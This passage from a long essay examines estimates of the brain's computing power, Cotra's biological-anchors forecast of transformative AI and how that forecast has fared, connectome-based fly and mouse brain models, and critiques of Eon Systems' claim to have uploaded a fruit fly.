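| Sandberg and Bostrom: cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power implied that hardware to match it already cost less than human labour. Grace pointed out that if the estimate was right, and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution would already have begun. It had not, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

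Moravec's forecast of hardware prices was fairly accurate. He expected a machine with the computing power of a brain to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, a graphics card that performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, for $1,599. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, far below the 100 terabytes he estimated for the brain. The card's computing speed does not by itself give it human abilities.

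### Carlsmith's range

Joseph Carlsmith reviewed estimates of the brain's computing power for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), consulting more than 30 experts. He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task that the brain can do, given the right software. He avoided asking how many are "equivalent" to the brain, which he compares in his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), to asking how many bricks are equivalent to a steel bridge. One can work out how many bricks would be enough to build a bridge across the same river, but a better design might need fewer.

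Carlsmith gave most weight to the cost of modelling the signals between cells:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Modelling whether each neuron fires gives the same range, if 10¹¹ neurons need between 100 and a million FLOP/s each. He assumed that learning fits within this budget and that slower chemical signals and other kinds of cell add little to the computation needed, but experts disagreed about both assumptions.

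Carlsmith's second method was Moravec's, which takes the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole. He objected that the retina does more than Moravec counted, such as anticipating motion and adapting to light. Neural networks that more fully predict the firing of the retina's output cells need perhaps 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling up from these networks gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. A similar calculation from the visual cortex came out close to his main range, but he called some of its inputs "very made-up".

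Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP/s. This suggests an upper limit for the brain, but not a strict one, because the brain may not compute in ordinary FLOPs. The last method, which Carlsmith did not vet, compares how fast brains and computers move information. One comparison gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

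Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. In 2020, ten graphics processors costing about $100,000 in total could reach the lower figure. Carlsmith warned that this did not mean AI as capable as the brain would come soon, since somebody would still have to create it.

### Biological anchors

Developers create such software by training, which takes far more computing than running the result. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore estimated when someone could afford to train a model with roughly the brain's computing power. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial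 Revolution did. Her main formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K·Pᵅ

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and K·Pᵅ is the number of rounds of feedback needed to set them. H, the horizon, is the length of one round, measured as the number of subjective seconds before it is clear whether a change has made the model better or worse.

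Cotra assumed that the AI model would perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times her central figure for the brain, to allow for the limits of 2020 designs. She gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. If training takes one round per parameter and each round lasts 30 seconds, the total is 10¹⁶ × 30 × 3 × 10¹⁴, or about 10³² operations. If each round lasts a year, the total is a million times larger. Cotra considered rounds of anywhere from a second to several years plausible and called their length her biggest uncertainty.

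She combined three versions of this calculation with three other "anchors". Epoch AI, a research organization, summarizes them as follows.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
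| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| All of the above are too low | | 10% |

At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 32 years of brain activity come to only about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra raised this figure substantially for the lifetime anchor, partly because engineered devices are usually less efficient than natural ones, and partly because so low a figure implied that existing programs might already be transformative. In 2022 Google used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train its language model PaLM. PaLM did not have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution, so matching the raw computation of a human upbringing was evidently not enough.

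Cotra then estimated when developers could afford such training. She assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and that spending on one training run would level off at 1% of the largest country's GDP. The resulting probability of transformative AI was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

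Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expected AI sooner, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. The essay set off a long debate, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. Yudkowsky noted that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy differently from brains, and they use computation differently too. He also expected researchers to find new methods long before they could afford to train a model by brute force.

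One reply is that Cotra asked only about the brute-force route. AI would arrive earlier if someone found a better one, so Epoch AI treats her date as a "soft upper bound". This allows for new methods but makes the date less informative as a best guess. Another reply is that ability has grown with computing power in a way it has not with watts. Moravec reported that a vision program needed 1 MIPS to track a white line and 100 MIPS to follow a road. This is good evidence that more computing power helps. It doesn't show that programs will reach human ability when they match the brain's estimated computing power, because that also depends on how much computation a program needs to do the work of a given amount of brain computation.

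### Bees and image classifiers

Researchers have rarely tried to measure that exchange rate. Cotra had supported her approach with the observation that vision programs were about as capable as bees and used a similar amount of computing. In 2021 Eleni Shor, then an Open Philanthropy intern, checked this on few-shot image classification, which means sorting new pictures into categories after seeing very few examples of each. Shor posted the work under the name guicost.

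The data on bees came from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze past a sample picture and then chose among four others, each beside a tube. The tube beside the matching picture led to sugar solution. After training the bees for three days with exact matches, the researchers gave them a harder test, in which the correct picture shared only a category with the sample: star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems or landscapes. The bees chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When all four pictures matched the sample in a control run, the bees could not find the sugar by smell.

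Shor compared the bees with a 2019 program by Lee and colleagues that sorted pictures into five categories, given one example of each, and was right 72.8% of the time. She estimated that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories, so the accuracies are only roughly similar. She had also picked the least accurate program on a list that went up to about 90%. But the bees probably had harder pictures, because two of their categories looked much alike and she estimated that they saw each picture at only about 20 by 20 pixels, compared with 32 by 32 for the program.

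The program used about 2 × 10⁷ operations per picture. Shor estimated the bee brain's computing power at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s by applying Carlsmith's estimates of the computation needed per neuron and per synapse to a million neurons and a billion synapses. She counted only the third of the brain most involved in vision and learning, and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. By this estimate, each choice takes the bee about 2 × 10¹⁰ operations, 1,000 times as many as the program used per picture.

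The ratio of 1,000 is very uncertain. The same calculation gives about 17 using the low ends of Carlsmith's ranges and about 90,000 using the high ends. If bees decide in half a second, all three ratios fall by a factor of ten.

The comparison is also unfair to bees, as Shor acknowledged. Lee and colleagues had built their program for this task, whereas the bees had trained only on exact matches and use their brains for much else. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented that bees also need their eyesight to judge movement and distance. A bee might recognize the right picture but fly somewhere else, in which case its performance would understate its ability. Shah guessed that a fairer ratio for forecasting would be about 20. Another reader objected that the comparison left out training, which accounts for most of a program's computing.

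A ratio of 1,000 moves the median date in Cotra's model from about 2050 to 2035, though Shor suggested moving it only to 2045. More broadly, the ratio depends on the task. Shor estimated that people use a few quadrillion times as much computation as a desktop computer to add numbers, so one result on sorting pictures can't establish the ratio for everything a person does.

### How the forecast has fared

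Cotra's median date is still decades away, but some of her inputs can already be checked against real data. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, draws on a 2025 analysis by John Crox. He looked at effective compute, which is the amount of computing used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

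Cotra's estimates were close on spending and on the price of computing. Her big error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the 30% she had forecast. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be made. Cotra had said that she spent the least time on this part of the model.

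Errors in the assumed growth rate compound. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, twelve orders of magnitude below 10³⁵, which is near the middle of Cotra's anchors. Closing that gap takes about 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year, but less than 12 at 10.7-fold. Crox's update of Davidson's model gave a date of about 2030. The new growth rates alone brought the date forward only to late 2034, and the rest of the change came from his judgement that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

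Some critics' objections have held up well. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two weakly supported numbers, giving the algorithm forecast as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research had expected faster algorithmic progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it needed ranges. The new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared, according to Astral Codex Ten, but his view that AI would come well before 2050 now looks better than Cotra's median.

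The retrospective mostly tests predictions of how fast computing and algorithms would grow. It can't test the anchors, because nobody will know how much computing power it takes to train transformative AI until somebody has built it. Astral Codex Ten notes that a date of 2030 matches what people in the field now expect, but this only shows that the forecast agrees with current opinion. A reader's comment, *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, raises the possibility, which can't be tested by rerunning the forecast, that social pressure largely settled the date in advance. If so, Cotra would have responded to a better figure for algorithms by adjusting something else to keep the answer reasonable.

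### From hardware to ability

If Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right, ordinary chips are powerful enough to do what a brain does, but people would still have to find and train the software. A chip that falls short of his figure might also be powerful enough, because a program may be more efficient than a brain, as Shor's classifier probably was on its one task.

These estimates also give a rough guide to when human-level AI might appear. Grace argued that it is more likely than usual to appear in the years when computers may be passing the brain's level, a period that stretched over half a century on the estimates she compared. If computers pass the whole range and human-level AI still hasn't appeared, that counts against the view that hardware is nearly all that matters.

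To show that a machine currently has the abilities of an animal or a person, somebody has to run a program on it and test what the program does. In 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 400 times Carlsmith's central estimate for a human brain, but nobody had a program that could make it as capable as a person.

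## Models built from wiring diagrams and cell recordings

One way to build a program with an animal's abilities would be to copy the animal's brain. Two recent models are steps toward this. One is based on a map of nearly all the connections in a fruit fly's brain, and the other on recordings from individual mouse neurons. Shared structure is better evidence of equivalence than a matching neuron count, since a random network can match the count. But a model can share only part of a brain's structure, and two networks with the same wiring can behave differently.

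### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 brain regions. It ran on Fugaku. IBM's C2 had 180 times as many neurons, but they were points. In the mouse model each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments, as Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who led the American side, told GeekWire. A compartment is a short stretch of the cell with its own voltage V, which changes according to

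C dV/dt = I(channels) + I(synapses) + I(neighbours)

C is the capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage. The terms on the right are the currents that flow in through ion channels, from synapses and from adjoining compartments. With 200 compartments per neuron, the model would have 1.8 billion compartments, slightly more than the number of neurons in C2. Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

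Much of the detail inside the simulated neurons came from Allen Institute measurements of individual mouse neurons' shapes and responses to injected current. The institute's *Perisomatic Single Neurons* describes how its researchers model a cell by keeping the measured branches and using a genetic algorithm to find how many channels of each type the cell should have. The algorithm tries many settings and recombines the best, fitting the model to the cell's responses to current steps of a single strength. The researchers then test the model on all the other currents they had applied to the same cell. The Fugaku neurons have 15 types of channel, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025), which led the Japanese side.

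The modellers simplified or inferred other parts. According to the *Specifications and Limitations* of Neulite, the simulator they used, the main channels are all located around the cell body, and a simple artificial axon replaces each neuron's real output fibre.

The team based the model's wiring on an atlas of the pathways between regions of the cortex, not on a connectome, which would map every synapse. They set rules for which populations of cells connect, and the software chose random positions for the synapses within those rules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest piece of mouse cortex mapped densely, synapse by synapse, is a cubic millimetre with about 120,000 neurons.

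The model also lacks plasticity, so its connections don't change with experience. It has no neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons respond. It has no detailed sensory input either. Neulite accepts only a constant current, so the team could not feed the network recorded spikes from a mouse's eye, for example.

The Allen Institute called the result a "virtual copy of a whole mouse cortex" and released a video of its resting activity. Neither the institute's announcement nor GeekWire's report compares that activity with recordings from a living mouse. The tests on single cells can't replace that comparison, because accurate cells with the wrong connections can still produce the wrong activity. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a model is not necessarily "complete or accurate" just because a supercomputer can run it, and that the work concerned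 technical feasibility. The simulation shows that a computer can run a cortex-sized network of detailed cells, which is much less than "copy" suggests.

### A fly brain tested in living flies

A much simpler model has better evidence behind it. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They started from FlyWire, a connectome reconstructed from electron-microscope images of an adult female fruit fly's brain. The model includes 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

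The next step was to decide which neurons excite other cells and which inhibit them. Other researchers had already trained a program to predict which neurotransmitter (chemical signal) each synapse releases. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output synapses seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and treated all others as excitatory.

Every neuron is a point neuron, with the same equation for its voltage v and a second one for its input g:

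T dv/dt = g − (v − V₀)

τ dg/dt = −g

The resting voltage V₀ is −52 millivolts, and the threshold for a spike is −45. The voltage drifts back to rest with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds, and the input fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. Each spike changes g in the cells downstream by

w = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts,

with a plus sign for excitatory neurons and a minus sign for inhibitory ones. Because g fades quickly, a single spike raises the voltage of a resting cell by at most about 16% of w. It would therefore take a connection of roughly 160 synapses for one spike to make the next cell fire. Through weaker connections, several spikes have to arrive close together.

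The team tuned only one number, the 0.275. They chose it so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis, which a fly extends to feed. MN9's response to sugar in the model is therefore partly built in, but the tuning did not determine which other neurons carry the signal.

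No neuron in the model fires until the team stimulates some of them. When the team made the sugar-sensing neurons fire at random times at a rate of 10 spikes a second, 45 neurons responded. At 200 spikes a second, 455 did. The team then stimulated the 200 most active neurons one by one, and in separate runs silenced them one by one while the sugar-sensing neurons fired. They found 47 neurons that responded to the sugar-sensing neurons and could each make MN9 fire when stimulated alone. Silencing any one of 14 of these cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth.

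The team also ran the control that Modha did not report for C2. They shuffled the connection weights and stimulated the sugar neurons again. MN9 responded robustly in every run with the real weights, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled weights. The real wiring may have had a small advantage because the team had tuned the model on it. Even so, this is strong evidence that the result depends on how a fly's brain is connected and not only on its size.

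The most convincing tests were of predictions that nobody had checked before. One involved taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to an attraction to low salt. In the model, these neurons inhibited MN9, but not enough to cancel a strong sugar signal. The team then used optogenetics, which uses light to activate genetically modified neurons, to switch on the Ir94e neurons in living flies. The flies extended the proboscis less often to weak sugar water but still responded to strong sugar water.

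Another of the model's predictions was about grooming. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same cell, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the group with 103 would strongly activate the cell, although someone reading the wiring diagram might expect both to do so. Recordings from flies matched the prediction. In the model, three inhibitory neurons held back the other group's signal, but the team had not yet tested this explanation in flies.

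### What the 95% measures

The Human Progress article *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, about a virtual fly that the company Eon Systems built on this model, credits the model with predicting "motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The figure matches the result of one experiment. Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the feeding region of the brain, testing each type in ten flies, and noted whether the rostrum extended. They compared this with whether MN9 fired in the model when they activated the same type at 50 spikes a second.

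| | Rostrum extended | Rostrum did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types did not extend the rostrum, so always predicting "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87%. The model identified 10 of the 14 types that did extend it. This is a good result for such a simple model, but it covers only a yes-or-no question about one segment of the proboscis, not how a fly walks, turns or decides where to go.

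Of the 164 predictions the team could test, including those on taste and grooming, 91% agreed with experiments, or 84% without the rostrum screen. Overall accuracy fell only to between 85% and 88% when the team made every synapse 30% weaker or stronger. Treating glutamate as excitatory had a larger effect, raising the false positive rate in the rostrum screen from 1% to 16% and eliminating the inhibition by Ir94e neurons.

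The model's errors also show the effects of what it leaves out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it would not. Phantom seems to inhibit a cell that itself inhibits the feeding pathway, so activating it in a fly probably lifts that inhibition. In the model, no neuron fires at rest, so there is no inhibition to lift. The model also failed on a type called Usnea, which seems to work through neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that the model omits. Shiu and colleagues therefore expect it to do poorly on circuits with a lot of background inhibition or chemical modulation, and they don't trust its absolute firing rates.

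### Why wiring does not settle function

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a reason not to conclude from the fly model that a connectome is nearly enough. White and colleagues published the wiring of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, and biologists have since completed about ten connectomes of it. Modellers have reproduced some of its behaviours in simulated bodies, but forty years later nobody has fully emulated the worm. One reason, as Seung pointed out in 2009, is the lack of good models of its cells. Another is that worm neurons also signal to each other without synapses. Shiu and colleagues cite recordings in which the worm's anatomy alone poorly predicted how activity spread between neurons.

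A circuit that controls part of a crab's stomach shows the problem in a simpler form. In the standard model, three cells joined by seven inhibitory synapses fire in a repeating order called the pyloric rhythm. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of this model, varying the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells. Most versions did not produce the normal rhythm, although all were variants of the same wiring diagram, so the diagram alone did not determine the activity. Very different versions also produced nearly the same rhythm, which means the settings could not be inferred from the rhythm.

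*When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* reports a similar result for a collection of model circuits whose cells all started and stopped firing in the same order. Across these circuits, seven of the 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the range the modellers allowed.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is

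r = k(w·x + I),

where x is the firing rate of the cell upstream, w is the strength of the synapse, I is any current that an experimenter injects, and k is how excitable the neuron is. With no injected current, a neuron with k = 2 and w = 3 fires at 6x, and so does one with k = 3 and w = 2. No amount of passive recording will tell them apart. Injecting a current does, because it adds 2I to the first neuron's rate and 3I to the second's.

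*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* also argues that perturbing real circuits can reveal differences between ones that seem identical. This is why activating and silencing cells in living flies tested Shiu's model better than matching a recording of their normal activity would have. Even if the Fugaku model closely matched a mouse's resting activity, many other settings of the model would remain possible.

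### Requirements for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues tried to turn the difference between simulation and emulation into a checklist. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

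Their table divides each of seven features into several levels, from pure simulation to what they call a "minimal brain emulation". The last two columns below show roughly where the fly and mouse models stand.

| Feature | Pure simulation | Minimal brain emulation | Shiu's fly brain | Fugaku mouse cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Random or artificial | Complete, verified connectome | Connectome of one fly | Rules based on data |
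| Neurons included | A small circuit | About the whole body | About 91% of the brain | About 13% of the brain |
| Cell types | One | Diverse, possibly including non-neuronal cells | Excitatory and inhibitory | Varied shapes and channels |
| Plasticity | None | Full, including growth and loss of connections | None | None |
| Detail of each neuron | Not specified | Compartments | A point | Hundreds of compartments |
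| Neuromodulation | None | Interacting systems with feedback | None | None |
| Time resolution | None or very coarse | Microseconds or faster | Single spikes | Single spikes |

Neither model meets the report's standard. The fly model has better wiring than the mouse model but worse cells. Shiu and Arkhipov, whose models these are, helped write the standard as two of the report's five authors.

Zanichelli and colleagues also propose that modellers should say "whole brain" only if they include at least 90% of the animal's neurons. A fly's brain has about 140,000, so Shiu's model just passes. The mouse model fails because it includes only about 9 million of roughly 70 million neurons, though its makers claim only a whole cortex. The rule is useful for checking headlines that describe a model of a cortex as a model of a brain, as headlines about IBM's cat model did.

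Whether a model qualifies as an emulation is also separate from how accurate it is. Zanichelli and colleagues call the match between a model's predictions and the animal "faithfulness", and meeting the minimum requirements doesn't guarantee any particular degree of it. A model could have every feature in the table and still behave wrongly because its synapses have the wrong strengths. Shiu's model doesn't qualify as an emulation, but it is fairly faithful in the circuits where the team tested it.

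Faithfulness is hard to measure for a whole brain because nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, mostly too slowly to detect single spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. No model scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every model.

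### Brinz's criteria for a duplicate

Brinz (2026) sets a different standard in *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*. Under this standard, a simulation only has to share a mathematical structure with its target, while a duplicate must also have the same relevant physical properties and work by the same relevant causal processes.

Brinz illustrates this with a model of a forest fire in which burning trees ignite their neighbours. A computer running the model simulates the fire. If students put candles on a chessboard and light them by hand according to the model's rules, the candles really burn, but the fire doesn't spread by itself. If they use matches placed close enough to light one another, they have duplicated the fire as far as that model describes it.

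To apply this to brains, Brinz takes a 2008 model by Izhikevich and Edelman with a million neurons and half a billion synapses, and asks what a physical object would need for the model to be true of it. The answer is a list of six criteria:

1. It has vast numbers of parts with the measurable properties of neurons, such as voltage and capacitance, and of synapses.
2. The neuron-like parts have spiking voltages.
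3. The activity depends on the transport of ions.
4. Dopamine and enzymes act on the synapse-like parts.
5. Those parts show both short-term and long-term plasticity.
6. The parts have appropriate connections.

Some of Brinz's criteria overlap with the features in Zanichelli and colleagues' table, such as plasticity and wiring. The main difference is the third criterion. An emulation can be a program, but no program on an ordinary computer, however accurate, could duplicate a brain by these criteria. Fugaku stores a neuron's voltage as a pattern of bits, and no ions cross a membrane. Brinz thinks existing devices separately meet each criterion, except perhaps the sixth.

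The list of criteria depends on the model Brinz chose. Izhikevich and Edelman avoided saying which physical processes their equations represent, so Brinz borrowed the part about ions from a more detailed theory of the neuron. A simpler model without dopamine would give a shorter list. Brinz accepts this and argues that people already judge duplicates relative to a purpose. For example, a metal artificial heart duplicates how a heart pumps, while a heart printed from human cells duplicates its tissue but can't pump blood. The criterion about ions seems too strict for a claim about behaviour or prediction. It matters more for a claim that a machine is conscious, if consciousness depends on the brain's physical processes, which philosophers dispute.

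### How much detail is enough

Researchers disagree about how much biology a model has to include. Shiu and colleagues showed that knowing the wiring and whether each synapse excites or inhibits can be enough to trace a signal from taste to movement, at least roughly. The Allen Institute quotes Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side of the Fugaku project, as saying that "God is in the details".

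Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, argue that wiring is not enough. Synapses that look alike under an electron microscope can have different effects, depending on their receptors and how their proteins are arranged. They want to image the molecules in a piece of tissue, measure how the same tissue responds to perturbations, and train a program on many such pairs. The program could then estimate synapse strengths and cell properties from images alone, with a margin of uncertainty for each. Nobody has the paired data to train it yet. Shiu is a co-author, so he evidently doesn't think his own model's success settles the question.

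Another approach is to estimate the unknown parameters by training the model on a task. Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the fly's visual system from its connectome and trained it to do a visual task. The trained model predicted the activity of real neurons. Kording and colleagues object that parameters found this way may fit only the task the modeller assumed, and may need refitting for another.

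How much biological detail a model needs is a strictly empirical question, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Nobody knows, for example, how much glial cells, hormones and direct electrical connections between neurons each matter. They propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, fish and flies to find out.

How much detail a model neuron needs probably depends on the claim. Point neurons were good enough to predict which cells make a fly extend its proboscis. They would not help much in predicting the effect of a drug that blocks one type of ion channel, because they have no ion channels. The Fugaku neurons have channels, but someone would still have to compare the model's response to such a drug with a mouse's.

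Kording and colleagues suggest two early tests of their approach. The first is to apply it to the retina, where scientists can control the light input, record the spikes it produces, and already know the cell types well. If the method fails even there, they write, the whole programme fails. The second is to add molecular data to the connectome of *C. elegans* and see whether the resulting model predicts the worm better than one based on wiring alone.

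## Behaviour that resembles the original

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that wants to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by the brain model that Shiu and colleagues had published. On the left of the screen, the fly walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself, walks on and starts to eat. On the right, points of light flicker in the shape of a fly's brain. Posts about the video drew millions of views. Viewers had little to judge it by except the fly's movements, which were very much like a real fly's.

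### What Eon claimed

Alex Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of Eon, wrote that viewers were seeing "a copy of a biological brain", not an animation or a program trained to mimic biology. ISPR's *Researchers upload model of fly’s brain to Matrix, let it control virtual body* (2026) reproduces his statement. On 8 March, Eon's chief executive, Andregg, went further in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), describing the result as "a real uploaded animal". Uploading an animal would mean moving it into a computer, so the word implies at least an emulation.

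Andregg also claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly but did not say what this measured. The number probably comes from Shiu and colleagues, whose model agreed with experiments on 91% of the predictions they could test. About two thirds of those predictions concerned whether activating a type of neuron would make a fly extend part of its proboscis. If so, the figure describes a brain model without a body and does not measure how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matches that of real flies.

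### How the virtual fly works

The company explained its method two days later in a much more cautious post, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The program runs in a loop with four steps:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, and the program activates matching sensory neurons in the brain model. Invisible taste cues near the banana activate taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
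2. The brain model computes how activity spreads from those neurons.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord). It converts this activity into simple commands, such as a walking speed or a turn.
4. Separate programs called controllers turn the commands into movements of the body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

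The brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, which Eon warned may be too slow for some behaviours. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan of a real fly. A physics engine computes the forces on it.

In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's signals into coordinated leg movements. Eon's model doesn't include the nerve cord. For walking, the team slightly modified existing NeuroMechFly controllers, which other researchers had trained by imitation learning. In this method, a program adjusts a controller until its movements match recorded ones. The controllers could therefore coordinate six legs before anyone connected them to a brain model.

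| What the viewer sees | What the brain model contributes | What people chose or trained |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | The activity of a neuron type called oDN1 | A trained controller moves the legs |
| Turning | The activity of two types, DNa01 and DNa02 | Eon chose how much this activity turns the fly, and the controller moves the legs |
| Cleaning the antennae | A signal that passes from touch neurons to grooming neurons | A trained controller makes the cleaning movements |
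| Eating | A signal that passes from sugar neurons to the motor neuron MN9 | Eon chose MN9 as the trigger for feeding |

The choices in the last column matter. Suppose a modeller uses the simplest possible rule for steering,

turning speed = g × (r₁ − r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the firing rates of the steering neurons on the two sides of the brain. The connectome doesn't supply g. If g is too small the fly walks past the banana, and if it is too large the fly spins. A modeller who adjusts g until the fly arrives has supplied part of the behaviour. Eon acknowledged that its own mappings were "somewhat arbitrarily chosen by hand", including how strongly each event in the virtual world should activate the sensory neurons.

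Eon added a second published model, which covers 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, and passed its activity to the matching neurons in the main brain model. The company called these signals "decorative" because they hardly affected what the fly did. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* says that the flickering lights in the video show this visual model's activity. If so, the part of the video that looks most like a working brain has the least to do with the fly's behaviour. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) summarizes Eon's post but, despite Eon's caveat about vision, says that the fly uses its visual pathways to navigate.

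The brain model does contribute to the virtual fly's behaviour. Shiu and colleagues showed, by shuffling the connection weights, that whether a taste of sugar leads to feeding depends on the model's connections. A virtual fly with shuffled wiring would probably fail to eat, but it might still walk just as gracefully if something activated the walking neurons.

*The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, a post on the Substack newsletter The Innermost Loop, overstated the brain model's role when it credited the "emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" with driving several distinct behaviours. The model selects among a few behaviours, and the controllers carry them out. A very short script could make much the same selection: if there is dust, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise walk towards the food. Eon's post doesn't report a comparison with such a script, or with a random network in place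 of the connectome.

Eon compared the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Knowing their positions lets you predict a lot about the car's path without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of the method as engineering, but it also shows why the video is weak evidence, since a car can stay on the road whether a person or a computer is steering it.

### Objections and replies

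Several neuroscientists asked for evidence that Eon had not published. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, expected a technical report with enough detail for others to reproduce the work. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, wanted a comparison with data from real flies on "clearly defined metrics". "Also, the fly does not fly," he added. Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports both comments. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* appeared, Eon had released code for the brain model, which was already known from 2024, but not the new code joining the brain to the body.

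Eon's model includes neurotransmitters and synapse strengths in a crude form, but these are guesses from anatomy, not measurements of what the synapses do. Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, slightly overstated the problem when he told The Verge that Eon had the connections but not the neurotransmitters or the strengths of the synapses, and so was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain.

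The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, argued that a body that can already balance and walk would hide the mistakes of even a much better brain model, because it turns a noisy or badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world may hide them too. If there is only one sensible thing to do at each moment, an observer can't tell whether the model is deciding anything. Srinivas Turaga, who leads a research group at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, similarly said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly.

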